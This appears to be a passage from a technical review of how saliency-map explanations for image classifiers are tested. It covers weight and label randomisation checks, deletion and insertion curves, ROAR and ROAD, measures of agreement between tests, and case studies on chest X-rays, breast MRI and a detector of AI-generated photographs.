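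The result for Integrated Gradients depends on how the maps are compared. In the map for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline was still visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised many of the model's blocks. The rank correlation with the original map also stayed high when the signs of the values were ignored, but with the signs kept it fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, report an early reply by Sundararajan and Taly, two of the method's inventors, that Integrated Gradients passes if the signs are kept.

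A simplified case shows why the two correlations differ. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients multiplies a pixel's brightness by an average gradient, so two random networks would give pixel $i$ the scores

$$x_i u_i \quad \text{and} \quad x_i v_i$$

where $x_i$ is the brightness of the pixel and $u_i$ and $v_i$ are unrelated random gradients. The signed scores are uncorrelated, because $u_i$ and $v_i$ are equally likely to agree or disagree in sign. But without the signs, both scores still contain $x_i$, so they tend to be large at the same bright pixels. Adebayo and colleagues tried this directly by multiplying images by random vectors, and found that the structure of the image dominated the result. The effect is strongest for MNIST, where only the digit can light up against the black background.

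The label test gave similar results. The gradient maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Many scores in the Integrated Gradients maps changed sign, but the digit remained easy to see. Adebayo and colleagues think an analyst could mistake such a map for a genuine explanation.

These verdicts involve some judgement, because Adebayo and colleagues set no similarity threshold for passing. They count Grad-CAM as sensitive to the weights, but on Inception v3 its maps stayed about as similar to the originals, measured by SSIM, as those of Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which they count as insensitive.

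### Why heatmaps resemble edge maps

An edge detector marks places where brightness changes sharply. It doesn't use a model or training data, so neither kind of randomisation affects it. Adebayo and colleagues compared edge maps with heatmaps of the same photographs and found that some heatmaps, especially those from Guided Backpropagation, were strikingly similar to the edge maps. Edge maps can also pick out features that look relevant to the class. Someone who expects the classifier to rely on a bird's beak will probably take a sharply drawn beak as confirmation.

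Adebayo and colleagues traced the resemblance to the structure of convolutional networks. Their example is a network with one layer, which slides a 3 × 3 filter $w$ over a grey-scale image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. Away from the border of the image, the gradient of the output $l$ for the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km}$$

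Here $a$ is 1 where the filter's result is positive and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform part of the image, such as a clear sky, all nine values of $a$ are the same, so every pixel gets the same gradient. Near an edge, some filter results are positive and others negative, so the gradient changes. This happens with both random and trained filters. Adebayo and colleagues only suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks. They also cite earlier theoretical work that concluded that Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image.

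Other researchers soon designed methods to pass the tests. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies two existing methods so that the outline of a bird largely disappears from the map as the network's weights become random. With the original methods, the outline remained visible. The change removes a misleading feature of the maps, but the scores for the trained network could still be wrong.

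### When the right map doesn't change

A trained network and a random one should produce similar maps on some images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) makes this point with MNIST, where the digit is the only thing in the picture. A trained network has to use the digit, and a random network will respond to it too because the rest is blank. Many ImageNet photographs also show a single centred object. The same objection applies to the label test, because a network that memorises shuffled labels still has to tell training images apart, and MNIST images differ only in their strokes.

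Yona and Greenfeld therefore argue that the difference between the maps should be averaged over several tasks $t$ to which the image $x$ could belong:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\, \Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

$S$ is the heatmap, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random network. The whole sum can be nonzero even if the difference on one task is about zero.

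They designed tasks for which a random network's map would be wrong, and compared Guided Backpropagation with the plain gradient. In one task, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise the damaged images. On intact digits, this network's Guided Backpropagation map clearly differed from a random network's. In another task, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to classify the shape and another to classify the digit. Both networks were 99% accurate, and both attribution methods highlighted the object relevant to each network's task.

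The third experiment used pairs of small photographs placed side by side. One came from a group of classes that determined the label, such as espresso or banana, and the other from a group that the network had to ignore, such as baboon or payphone. For an espresso next to a baboon, the maps covered both pictures when the network was random and when it had learned ImageNet but not this task. After the network was trained on the pairs to about 77% accuracy, both methods highlighted only the espresso.

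This is good evidence that Guided Backpropagation responds to the model in some settings, although Yona and Greenfeld judged example maps by eye, which Adebayo and colleagues had warned against. It is also consistent with the nearly identical maps for "cat" and "dog" that Selvaraju and colleagues found, because their network had learned to recognise both animals, whereas the one trained on pairs had learned to ignore the baboon. But someone who wants to explain how a model classified a particular photograph needs to know whether the map for that photograph depends on the model, and success on specially designed images can't show this. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones, because both methods they tested pass.

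*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified was sensitive to the weights, but that the results also depended on how the weights were randomised. Adebayo and colleagues, however, had obtained the same results whether they drew the weights from a normal or a uniform distribution.

### Noise gets the best score

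Binder and colleagues found that the weight test and tests that alter the image gave different results. For three networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each image, one by one, with blurred copies and measured how far the output fell. Guided Backpropagation did much better than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, although it does worse than them in the weight test. Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network and divides it at each layer according to how much each input contributed, also did much better. Binder and colleagues acknowledge the usual drawbacks of altered images, but their test uses the trained network that people use in practice.

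One reason for the disagreement is that the similarity measures reward noise. In each window of two maps $A$ and $B$, SSIM multiplies a comparison of the average scores by the factor

$$\frac{c + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)}{c + \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B)}$$

where $c$ is a constant. If the scores in the two maps vary independently, their covariance is zero. The factor is then close to zero as long as the variances are much larger than $c$. In the weight test, a similarity near zero counts as an excellent result. Binder and colleagues prove that, as long as the covariance isn't negative, no map can do better than an uncorrelated one. The same is true of rank correlation.

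An edge map and a map of fresh random noise both ignore the model, but the edge map fails the weight test while the noise gets a nearly perfect score. Pure noise could be detected by running the method twice on the trained network, because the two maps would differ. This check would miss the speckle in a plain gradient map, which is the same every time. Binder and colleagues think this speckle partly explains why gradient methods do so well on the weight test.

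The order of randomisation also matters. If a network's early layers don't respond to a lake in the background, the later layers can't make the output depend on it. A faithful map should therefore leave the lake dark before and after the later layers are randomised. Parts of the image that strongly activate the early layers also tend to remain important after this randomisation. Suppose a neuron receives two equally large groups of positive activations, one at least ten times as strong as the other. If the stronger group's total contribution is positive, the formula of Binder and colleagues gives the weaker group at most a 3% chance of matching it under random weights.

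Many networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the end of a ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained correlated with the original ones, and the LRP map hardly changed. The network still behaved much as before, so a map that changed completely would have been misleading. They conclude that the weight test should be used only to check whether the weights affect a map, not to rank the methods that pass.

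#### Revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the weight test. They randomised layers from the input upwards, which destroys the early features first. To reduce noise, they averaged each method's maps over 50 slightly altered copies of the image before comparing them. This made gradient methods look less sensitive to the weights and barely affected Guided Backpropagation. The largest gap in SSIM between methods narrowed only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 for VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 for ResNet-18.

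Another version of the test doesn't compare the maps pixel by pixel. It asks how much more disordered a map becomes when the whole network is random:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the original map, $\hat e$ the map of the random network and $\xi$ the entropy of a histogram of the scores. The entropy is low if most pixels have similar scores and high if the scores are spread evenly over many values. A positive $q$ means that the map lost structure, as expected.

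This version places Guided Backpropagation above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, contrary to the original ranking. No method was best on all four combinations of network and dataset, and in some of them Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and one version of LRP ranked slightly below a random map. Hedström and colleagues also measured the reliability of the tests on a scale from 0 to 1, by checking whether the results stay stable under small disturbances and change under large ones. The entropy version was modestly more reliable, scoring between 0.55 and 0.74, compared with 0.52 to 0.69 for the original. Every attribution method's maps changed to some degree when the network became random, so Hedström and colleagues consider all the methods, including Guided Backpropagation, to have passed the yes-or-no test.

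The entropy version has a serious limitation for someone who reports a region, because a histogram contains the values of the scores but not their positions. If the brightest area moved from a bird's head to the sky and the distribution of scores stayed the same, $q$ would be zero. Conversely, $q$ could be large even if the same area remained brightest.

### Applying the tests to a region

XRAI pools the scores of Integrated Gradients over segments of the image. Kapishnikov and colleagues argue that XRAI must therefore depend on the model if Integrated Gradients does. As evidence, they show two maps for a handwritten digit, made with black and white baselines. The scores lie on the digit for a network trained on correct labels and are scattered for one trained on random labels. However, both maps show Integrated Gradients before pooling, not the output of XRAI.

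If the pixel scores didn't depend on the model, the pooled scores couldn't either. But even if the pixel scores do depend on the model, the ranking of segments may not, because many different sets of pixel scores can produce the same ranking. For example, all the scores could change while the bird's head still came first.

The segments come from the image alone, so pooling a random network's scores over them will still produce regions with the outlines of heads, wings and leaves. Pooling can therefore hide a failure. A user might notice that something was wrong from an unpooled map of scattered dots, but averaging the dots over segments can make the map look like a sensible explanation.

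Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested XRAI directly in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. They trained Inception v3 networks to recognise pneumonia and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in chest X-rays, then randomised the weights from the top down. A method passed if the SSIM between its maps from the trained and fully random networks was below the average SSIM of 50 random pairs of maps from the trained network. The two maps for one X-ray therefore had to differ more than maps for two different X-rays did on average. The table gives each SSIM with its threshold in brackets.

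| | Adebayo and colleagues | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | passed | 0.250 (0.239), failed | 0.173 (0.200), passed |
| Grad-CAM | passed | 0.430 (0.435), passed | 0.369 (0.542), passed |
| Guided Backpropagation | failed | 0.355 (0.359), passed | 0.234 (0.299), passed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | failed | 0.409 (0.627), passed | 0.494 (0.564), passed |
| Integrated Gradients | mixed | 0.306 (0.239), failed | 0.230 (0.212), failed |
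| XRAI | not tested | 0.814 (0.631), failed | 0.723 (0.646), failed |

XRAI failed on both datasets, by a wider margin than Integrated Gradients. For pneumothorax, its maps for the trained network were more similar to the random network's maps than to a second trained network's (SSIM 0.643). For pneumonia, they were more similar to the second trained network's maps (SSIM 0.836). Some of the other results are less clear. Guided Backpropagation, for example, passed the pneumothorax test by only 0.004, and its similarity stayed above the threshold until the last step of the randomisation.

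Arun and colleagues conclude that XRAI is insensitive to what the model learned. This conclusion is probably too strong, because XRAI pools scores over image segments and the similarity threshold doesn't account for that. The threshold comes from maps of different X-rays, which have different segments, but the trained and random networks are compared on the same X-ray, so their maps share segments. The shared outlines could raise the similarity above the threshold even if the two networks ranked the segments quite differently. A fairer threshold would come from maps made by pooling random scores over the segments of the same image.

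Another result in the same paper suggests that XRAI depends on the weights to some extent. In both datasets, its maps matched the areas marked by radiologists significantly better for the trained network than for the random one. However, a shorter paper by the same group, *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020), found no significant decline for XRAI on pneumonia images with either random weights or randomly flipped labels.

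Neither paper compares which segment came first, and that is what matters for a single-region report. The overall similarity of two maps is a poor guide to it. Suppose a picture of a bird has four segments of equal size, with these pooled scores:

| | Head | Wing | Tail | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Random network | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The reported region moves from the head in one map to the tail in the other, but the correlation between the maps is still 0.90, mostly because both give the sky a low score. The correlation alone would therefore suggest that the method ignores the model. In other cases, the maps may differ in thousands of unimportant pixels while the same segment still ranks first.

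A more direct test would keep the image, the segments and the pooling rule fixed, randomise the whole network several times and count how often the original top segment comes first again. If all 48 segments were equally likely to come first, this would happen by chance about 2% of the time, but averaging favours small segments. If one small segment came first in half of all maps of pure noise, two such maps would have the same top segment at least a quarter of the time. Noise maps pooled over the same image's segments would therefore give a better baseline than 2%.

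The pooling rule could also determine which segment ranks first. Suppose one segment has a brightness of 0.8 and another 0.2, and a random network's gradients have the same average magnitude in both. With a black baseline, the bright segment's average absolute score will be about four times the dark one's, whatever the random weights are. If the trained network also ranks the bright segment first, that ranking may not depend on anything it learned. Averaging signed scores instead would mostly cancel them out within each segment, so the top segment would vary from one random network to the next.

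A high rate of agreement would not prove that the region is wrong, for the reason Yona and Greenfeld give. If the image contains one object on a plain background, the same segment may score highest whether or not the model has been trained. The test is more informative for images with several objects that could support the label. A low rate of agreement would be weak evidence that the region is right, because a method that picked segments at random would also produce it.

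### What a pass is worth

Researchers now apply the weight test to networks very different from those Adebayo and colleagues designed it for. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends both tests to models that locate objects as well as name them. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies cascading weight randomisation to HiT, a vision transformer designed to show the contribution of each patch. The similarity between the original and randomised maps was low, though somewhat higher by Pearson correlation than by rank correlation. The paper presents this as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees", but random noise would have produced a similarity at least as low.

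*GeoXplain* (2026), which explains the forecasts of the weather model Aurora, is more careful. It checks its maps with a cascade and with five fully random versions of the network. Using five helps because a single random network might produce an unusual map. The paper describes passing these checks as necessary for trustworthy maps but not enough to establish their scientific validity. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy with a checklist for reporting such maps, takes the same view of both randomisation tests.

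A saliency map should be required to differ between a trained and an untrained network only where the two ought to give different maps. In those cases, a map that stays the same can't support a claim about the model, but one that changes may still give the highest score to a region the model doesn't need.

*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition* (Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) reports Grad-CAM maps for a small network that recognises hand signs. The paper concludes that the predictions follow the signing hand, based on the weight test and on deletion and insertion tests. The weight test can help rule out that the maps highlight the hand only because of its outline. It doesn't show what the network would predict without the hand, so support for the conclusion has to come from the deletion and insertion tests.

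## Whether removing the region changes the prediction

An analyst can test whether a classifier needs a region by replacing the region and running the classifier again. Researchers usually apply this check to a whole saliency map, removing parts of the image in order of score and recording how quickly the output falls. Unlike the randomisation tests, which compare maps with one another, removal tests compare a map with the behaviour of the model it is supposed to explain.

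### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion curve starts from the intact image. At each step, the program replaces the highest-scoring remaining part, so a good ranking should make the output fall early. An insertion curve starts from a fully replaced image and restores the parts in the same order, so a good ranking should make the output rise early. A small area under the deletion curve and a large area under the insertion curve count as good results.

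The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) expresses the deletion result as an average drop. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, define it as

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=1}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle$$

Here $x^{(0)}$ is the intact image, $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ removals, $f$ is the output for the class the model originally chose, and the angle brackets stand for the average over all test images.

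Suppose an image has four segments and the classifier starts with a confidence of 0.9. The table gives the confidence after each removal for two maps, and the average for segments removed in random order.

| Segments removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.52 |
| Map 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Random order | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.40 |

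For map 1, the drops are 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, which add up to 2.6, and dividing by 5 gives 0.52. The two maps score nearly the same, and both beat the random order. But removing the top segment of map 1 causes a drop of 0.5, while removing the top segment of map 2 causes a drop of only 0.1, less than the average for a random segment. Someone who reports a single region should therefore look at the first step of the curve, because the area depends mostly on later steps.

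A program can also remove the lowest-scoring parts first, in which case the output should stay high for as long as possible. *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that restoring the top parts produces the same image as removing all the others, provided the replacement is the same. An insertion curve is therefore a lowest-first deletion curve read backwards. Insertion is closer to testing whether the top parts are sufficient, and highest-first deletion to testing whether they are necessary, although both curves usually record confidence instead of the label.

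### When another region backs it up

A deletion test can reject a region that is sufficient for the prediction. Suppose a picture has ten segments and shows two birds, each filling one segment. The classifier's output is 0.9 if at least one bird is visible and 0.1 if neither is. One map ranks the first bird at the top and the second at the bottom. A search that ranks segments by how much they add could produce this map, because the second bird adds nothing once the first is visible. Deleting the first bird leaves the output at 0.9 because the second is still visible, so the test can reject the first bird's segment even though that segment alone is enough to produce 0.9.

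| | AOPC | Output with only the top segment visible |
|---|---|---|
| One bird first, the other last | 0.07 | 0.9 |
| Both birds first | 0.65 | 0.9 |
| Random order, on average | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The output for the first map stays at 0.9 until the last step, so the map's AOPC is far below that of a random order, even though its top segment is enough for the prediction. The output stays high because the remaining segments are also enough. Hiding the head in the earlier four-patch picture does not change the label for the same reason.

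Before rejecting a region that fails the deletion test, an analyst should therefore check whether it is sufficient.

### Retraining on the altered images

The main objection to deletion tests, raised by Sundararajan and colleagues, is that the output may fall only because the altered image is unlike the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). When they replaced 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs at random, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in this way reached 63.53%. The altered images still contained most of the information needed for classification, but the original network could not use it.

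Hooker and colleagues' test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), computes a saliency map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the mean colour, and trains new networks from scratch on the modified images. If the attribution method is good, the new networks' accuracy should fall quickly as more pixels are replaced. They trained five networks for each setting, using photographs from ImageNet, Birdsnap and Food 101.

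The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than random rankings. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from several noisy copies of an image, did worse than a single map. Two variants did much better than random. One squares the maps before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, uses their variance.

#### What the retrained network measures

The retrained network is not the one whose prediction the map explains. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and their own artificial example shows why it matters. Each data point has 16 features, generated by

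$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}, \qquad y = (z > 0)$$

The label $y$ depends only on $z$, and $a$ is non-zero for just four features, so only those four contain information about the label. The other terms are noise, and $\eta$ is shared by all the features. Hooker and colleagues removed the 12 uninformative features first, following the worst possible ranking. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but when they retrained the model it held until all 12 were gone, which was 75% of the features. They conclude that without retraining, the test wrongly gives a bad ranking a good score.

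Another reading of this result is that the original model uses the 12 features to cancel noise. They reveal the shared noise $\eta$, so a linear model can weight them to subtract it from the other four. If a model does this, its accuracy should fall when they are removed, whereas the retrained model has learned to predict without them. On this reading, deletion without retraining correctly identifies what the original model uses, while ROAR identifies where the information is.

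The same difference appears in the earlier case of images made of two identical halves. Even if the original classifier used only the left half, a retrained network can learn to use the right one, so accuracy may not fall. Hooker and colleagues recognise that redundant features can keep accuracy from dropping, and they test several removal levels to find the point where it collapses. ROAR also evaluates a method over a whole dataset, so it can't show whether the region in one photograph mattered. Tomsett and colleagues left ROAR out of their study for this reason and because it requires so much computation.

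#### Filling holes from neighbouring pixels

ROAD, short for "remove and debias", fills each removed pixel with an estimate based on its neighbours, so the original network can be tested without retraining. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, describe it as a response to evidence that fixed replacement values distort the results. The filled image looks more like a photograph, but a good estimate may also restore some of the evidence the test was meant to remove, as blurring can.

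### Tests that reward smooth maps

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied ROAR to CIFAR-10. For Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and DeepSHAP (a fast Shapley method), accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels were removed. Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations did best, slightly ahead of the paper's own method, InputIBA. The paper suggests that their smooth maps gave them an advantage, and smoothing the InputIBA maps largely eliminated the difference.

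Song, Cha and Seo (2023) investigated this effect in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, using CIFAR-10, house numbers and bird photographs. They altered finished maps without using the model or the data. Such a step can't add information about the model, according to the data processing inequality from information theory, but it often improved the ROAR score. They attributed the improvement to a bias towards blurry masks and found the same pattern with ROAD.

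This is probably because neighbouring pixels resemble one another. When scattered pixels are removed, a network can recover most of the missing information from the pixels next to them, but removing a solid patch takes out those neighbours too. Pooling scores over superpixels also produces solid patches, so this bias may partly explain why Hartley and colleagues' pooled scores did better than unpooled ones after retraining but worse in the ordinary deletion test.

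#### The more compact map was less faithful

People who want a single region may prefer a small, sharply bounded one. Ahmed and Syfullah compared Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++, a variant that weights each grid cell separately, on their network for recognising Bangla hand signs. Grad-CAM++ marked the fingers tightly, while Grad-CAM's maps covered the whole hand and some of the area around it. The table gives averages over 200 test images, with a blurred image as the replacement.

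| | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Loss of confidence after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 | 54% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 | 97% |
| Random order | 0.211 | 0.605 | not given |

Ahmed and Syfullah conclude that the network uses evidence from the whole hand, so the tighter map leaves out context that the network uses. The deletion and insertion results support this, because those tests remove or restore the same number of pixels for both maps at each step. The last column is weaker evidence because it comes from multiplying the image by the map. A compact map leaves less of the image visible, so some of the extra loss would occur even if both maps were equally good. Smoothness may also have helped Grad-CAM, although Song and colleagues studied ROAR and ROAD, not this test.

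Both maps clearly beat the random order, so they contain information about what the network uses. But a random order is a weak test of the paper's broader claim that the predictions follow the signing hand. In photographs taken to show a hand sign, the hand probably tends to be near the middle, so a central blob might also beat the random order. Comparing the maps with this blob would show how much they add to a simple guess about where the hand is.

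### Whether the tests agree

A measure can give the same result every time and still measure the wrong thing, but an inconsistent measure can't be trusted at all. Tomsett and colleagues checked the consistency of removal tests with a method from psychology, where researchers also lack a ground truth for what a questionnaire measures. They treated each image as a rater who ranks the attribution methods from best to worst, and calculated the agreement between raters with Krippendorff's alpha:

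$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every image produces the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics" ranked four attribution methods and an edge map on a small network trained on CIFAR-10. One measure was AOPC, the average drop in the network's output as pixels are removed, starting with either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring ones. Another was the correlation between each pixel's score and the effect of replacing that pixel alone. Removed pixels were replaced with either the dataset's average colour or random colours. The study found that the measures can be statistically unreliable for individual maps. The results also depended on details such as the replacement colour, and the measures did not seem to capture the same property.

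A method that scores best on average may still produce a poor map for a particular photograph. A good benchmark result for Grad-CAM, for example, is weak evidence that the region it highlights in one photograph is decisive.

Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, applied the same check to a measure that doesn't remove any part of the image. They arranged four photographs in a square, two of them from the target class, and calculated precision, the share of the positive scores that fell on those two. The table gives alpha for the ranking of eight attribution methods.

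| | ResNet-50 | VGG-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Cats and sports cars | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| Random ImageNet classes | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Two similar breeds of mountain dog | 0.25 | 0.14 |

This measure can rank the methods quite consistently, at least for ResNet-50 and classes that look different. Its main assumption, that only pictures of a class contain evidence for it, fails for the dog breeds. If a classifier can't separate two breeds well, photographs of one contain evidence for the other, and a faithful map would spread its scores over all four pictures.

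Different measures can also disagree even when agreement between images is high. Fresz and colleagues calculated several others that take negative scores into account, and these usually ranked the methods differently. B-cos, a type of network that produces its own maps, had high precision but a specificity close to zero, because it gives hardly any negative scores. Fresz and colleagues also point out that a map could get a perfect score by marking a single pixel in the right photograph.

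#### Why one map may not win every test

Guo and colleagues observe that measures of faithfulness often conflict, and look for a map that would be best on ten of them at once. Their proof assumes that the parts of an image can be scored so that if one set of parts has at least as high a total score as another, removing the first set lowers the output by at least as much as removing the second.

For some classifiers, no saliency map can score the parts of an image so that removals that change the label always have a higher total score than removals that don't. Suppose a picture shows two birds, and the classifier recognises a bird only if the head and tail of the same bird are both visible. Removing both heads changes the label, but removing the first bird's head and tail doesn't, because the second bird is still intact. The two heads must therefore have a higher total score than the first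 bird's head and tail, so the second bird's head must score higher than the first bird's tail. Removing both tails also changes the label, but removing the second bird's head and tail doesn't. By the same reasoning, the first bird's tail must score higher than the second bird's head, which contradicts the earlier result.

The proof does not guarantee that one map is best on every measure for a picture like this. Conflicting results may come from a limit of maps that give each part a single score, in addition to any noise in the tests.

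### Four ways to remove part of a breast scan

Poolpol and colleagues tested how much the method of removal matters for a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. Their dataset has 1,022 scans of single breasts, each labelled as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. The classifier, which processes a scan as a series of slices, was right for 57% of the 116 test scans.

The researchers removed patches in steps of 5%, using four methods. Two replaced the patches with black or white, using values outside the range of all the test scans. The third used the lowest value in the scan itself. The fourth, attention masking, needs no replacement value because it leaves the pixels unchanged and stops the transformer from using the patch. The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout adds gradients to attention rollout to make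 it specific to a class, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM.

| | Black | Lowest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |

With black patches, all the maps were about as good as a random order, but with attention masking, the best two were far better than random. Someone who had used only black patches might have concluded that none of the maps contained useful information. Poolpol and colleagues attribute the poor separation with black patches to how unfamiliar the altered scans look. The patches seem to have ruined the prediction wherever they were placed.

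The deletion results support a narrower conclusion than the paper's claim that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout took the first two places with all four replacements and never differed by more than 0.010. The lead over the random order changed much more. Because that lead determines whether a map counts as informative, the choice of replacement still matters a great deal.

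Attention masking seems the best of the four methods for a transformer, and Poolpol and colleagues used it for the rest of their tests. It doesn't fully resolve the objection about unfamiliar images, because scans with most of their patches missing may also differ from those the classifier was trained on.

#### Comparing maps that answer different questions

Poolpol and colleagues averaged the Grad-CAM maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients, to compare Grad-CAM fairly with attention rollout, which ignores the class. This raised Grad-CAM's deletion score, where lower is better, from 0.336 to 0.475. That is worse than attention rollout's 0.413 and close to the 0.512 of a random order. Much of Grad-CAM's lead therefore seems to come from targeting a specific class.

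Which method scores better can also depend on the part of the curve researchers examine. Over the first 30% of removals, Gradient Attention Rollout scored slightly better than Grad-CAM (0.110 against 0.117, where lower is better), although the confidence intervals overlap. These early steps are the most relevant to reporting a single region.

A reader could not have predicted these results by looking at the maps. In a scan with a malignant lesion, all the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion, but their average deletion results differed widely. In a scan without a lesion, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout produced noticeably different maps, even though their average results were almost identical. Two methods can therefore do equally well in the deletion test and still lead a doctor to look at different places.

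### Maps as evidence against a forged photograph

Kuturin and colleagues built a detector of AI-generated photographs in product reviews and asked whether a saliency map could justify the detector's decisions on appeal. For a map to qualify, deleting what it highlights had to lower the detector's logit by more than deleting what a control map highlights, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference had to lie above zero.

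#### Two detectors

Kuturin and colleagues built their detector from a large pretrained image encoder, which they left unchanged, and a small network trained on the encoder's output and 44 hand-designed image statistics. Their first version reached an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.9999, but it had mostly learned to recognise file formats, because the real photographs were WebP files and the fakes were JPEGs. When they converted the fakes to WebP, the area fell to 0.7254.

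They then retrained the detector with converted fakes, but it learned to recognise the conversion and gave fakes in their original format a median 0.0004 probability of being fake. For the final version, they passed both real and fake photographs through the same last encoding step. This raised the result on files in their original format from 0.680 with the earlier recipe to 0.892.

#### Seventeen maps against a random one

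Kuturin and colleagues compared 17 maps with a random map on the final detector. Two of the 17, a central blob and an edge map, were controls that do not depend on the detector. The test set contained 60 fully generated images and 200 real photographs in which an AI tool had edited one area. They deleted areas by blurring them.

Twelve maps beat the random map on edited photographs, and eight did so on generated images. Neither control was among them. The table shows some of the results. Its first two columns give the advantage in AOPC over the random map, and an asterisk marks an interval that includes zero. The last column shows how well the scores separate edited pixels from the rest, measured by average precision, where 1 is perfect.

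| | Edited photographs | Generated images | Overlap with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | +0.177 | +0.106 | few usable maps |
| Occlusion | +0.176 | +0.113 | 0.256 |
| Attention rollout | +0.159 | +0.078 | 0.360 |
| Region ensemble | +0.155 | +0.059 | 0.466 |
| Integrated Gradients | +0.119 | +0.069 | 0.180 |
| LayerCAM | +0.025* | +0.015* | 0.164 |
| Grad-CAM | +0.006* | −0.042 | 0.112 |
| Grad-CAM++ | −0.002* | −0.016* | 0.183 |
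| Central blob | +0.037* | −0.058 | 0.462 |
| Edge map | +0.015* | −0.037* | 0.380 |
| Random map | 0 | 0 | 0.170 |

The region ensemble, the researchers' own method, combines three maps: one from blurring each superpixel in turn, one from searching for a small region whose removal has a large effect, and one that marks patches whose encoder features are unusual. No Grad-CAM variant beat the random map on either set of images, although Grad-CAM was among the best methods in the breast MRI study. The two studies used different models and tasks, so a method's good result in one is little reason to trust it in the other.

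Attention rollout came third on both sets, although its maps contain nothing that the detector learned about forgeries. Rollout uses only the encoder, and Kuturin and colleagues trained only the small network on top of it, so its map of a given photograph would be the same if they had trained that network on random labels. Rollout can still find areas that affect the detector's output, so the deletion test cannot replace the randomisation tests.

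RISE had the largest advantage on edited photographs, but its map had no positive scores in 195 of the 200, so a display showing only positive evidence would have been blank for those photographs. The order of the scores was still informative because some areas were less negative than others. The detector also called 125 of the 200 edited photographs real. For those, the test measures what would further lower an already low score, and the map has no verdict of forgery to explain.

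#### The result depends on the detector and the replacement

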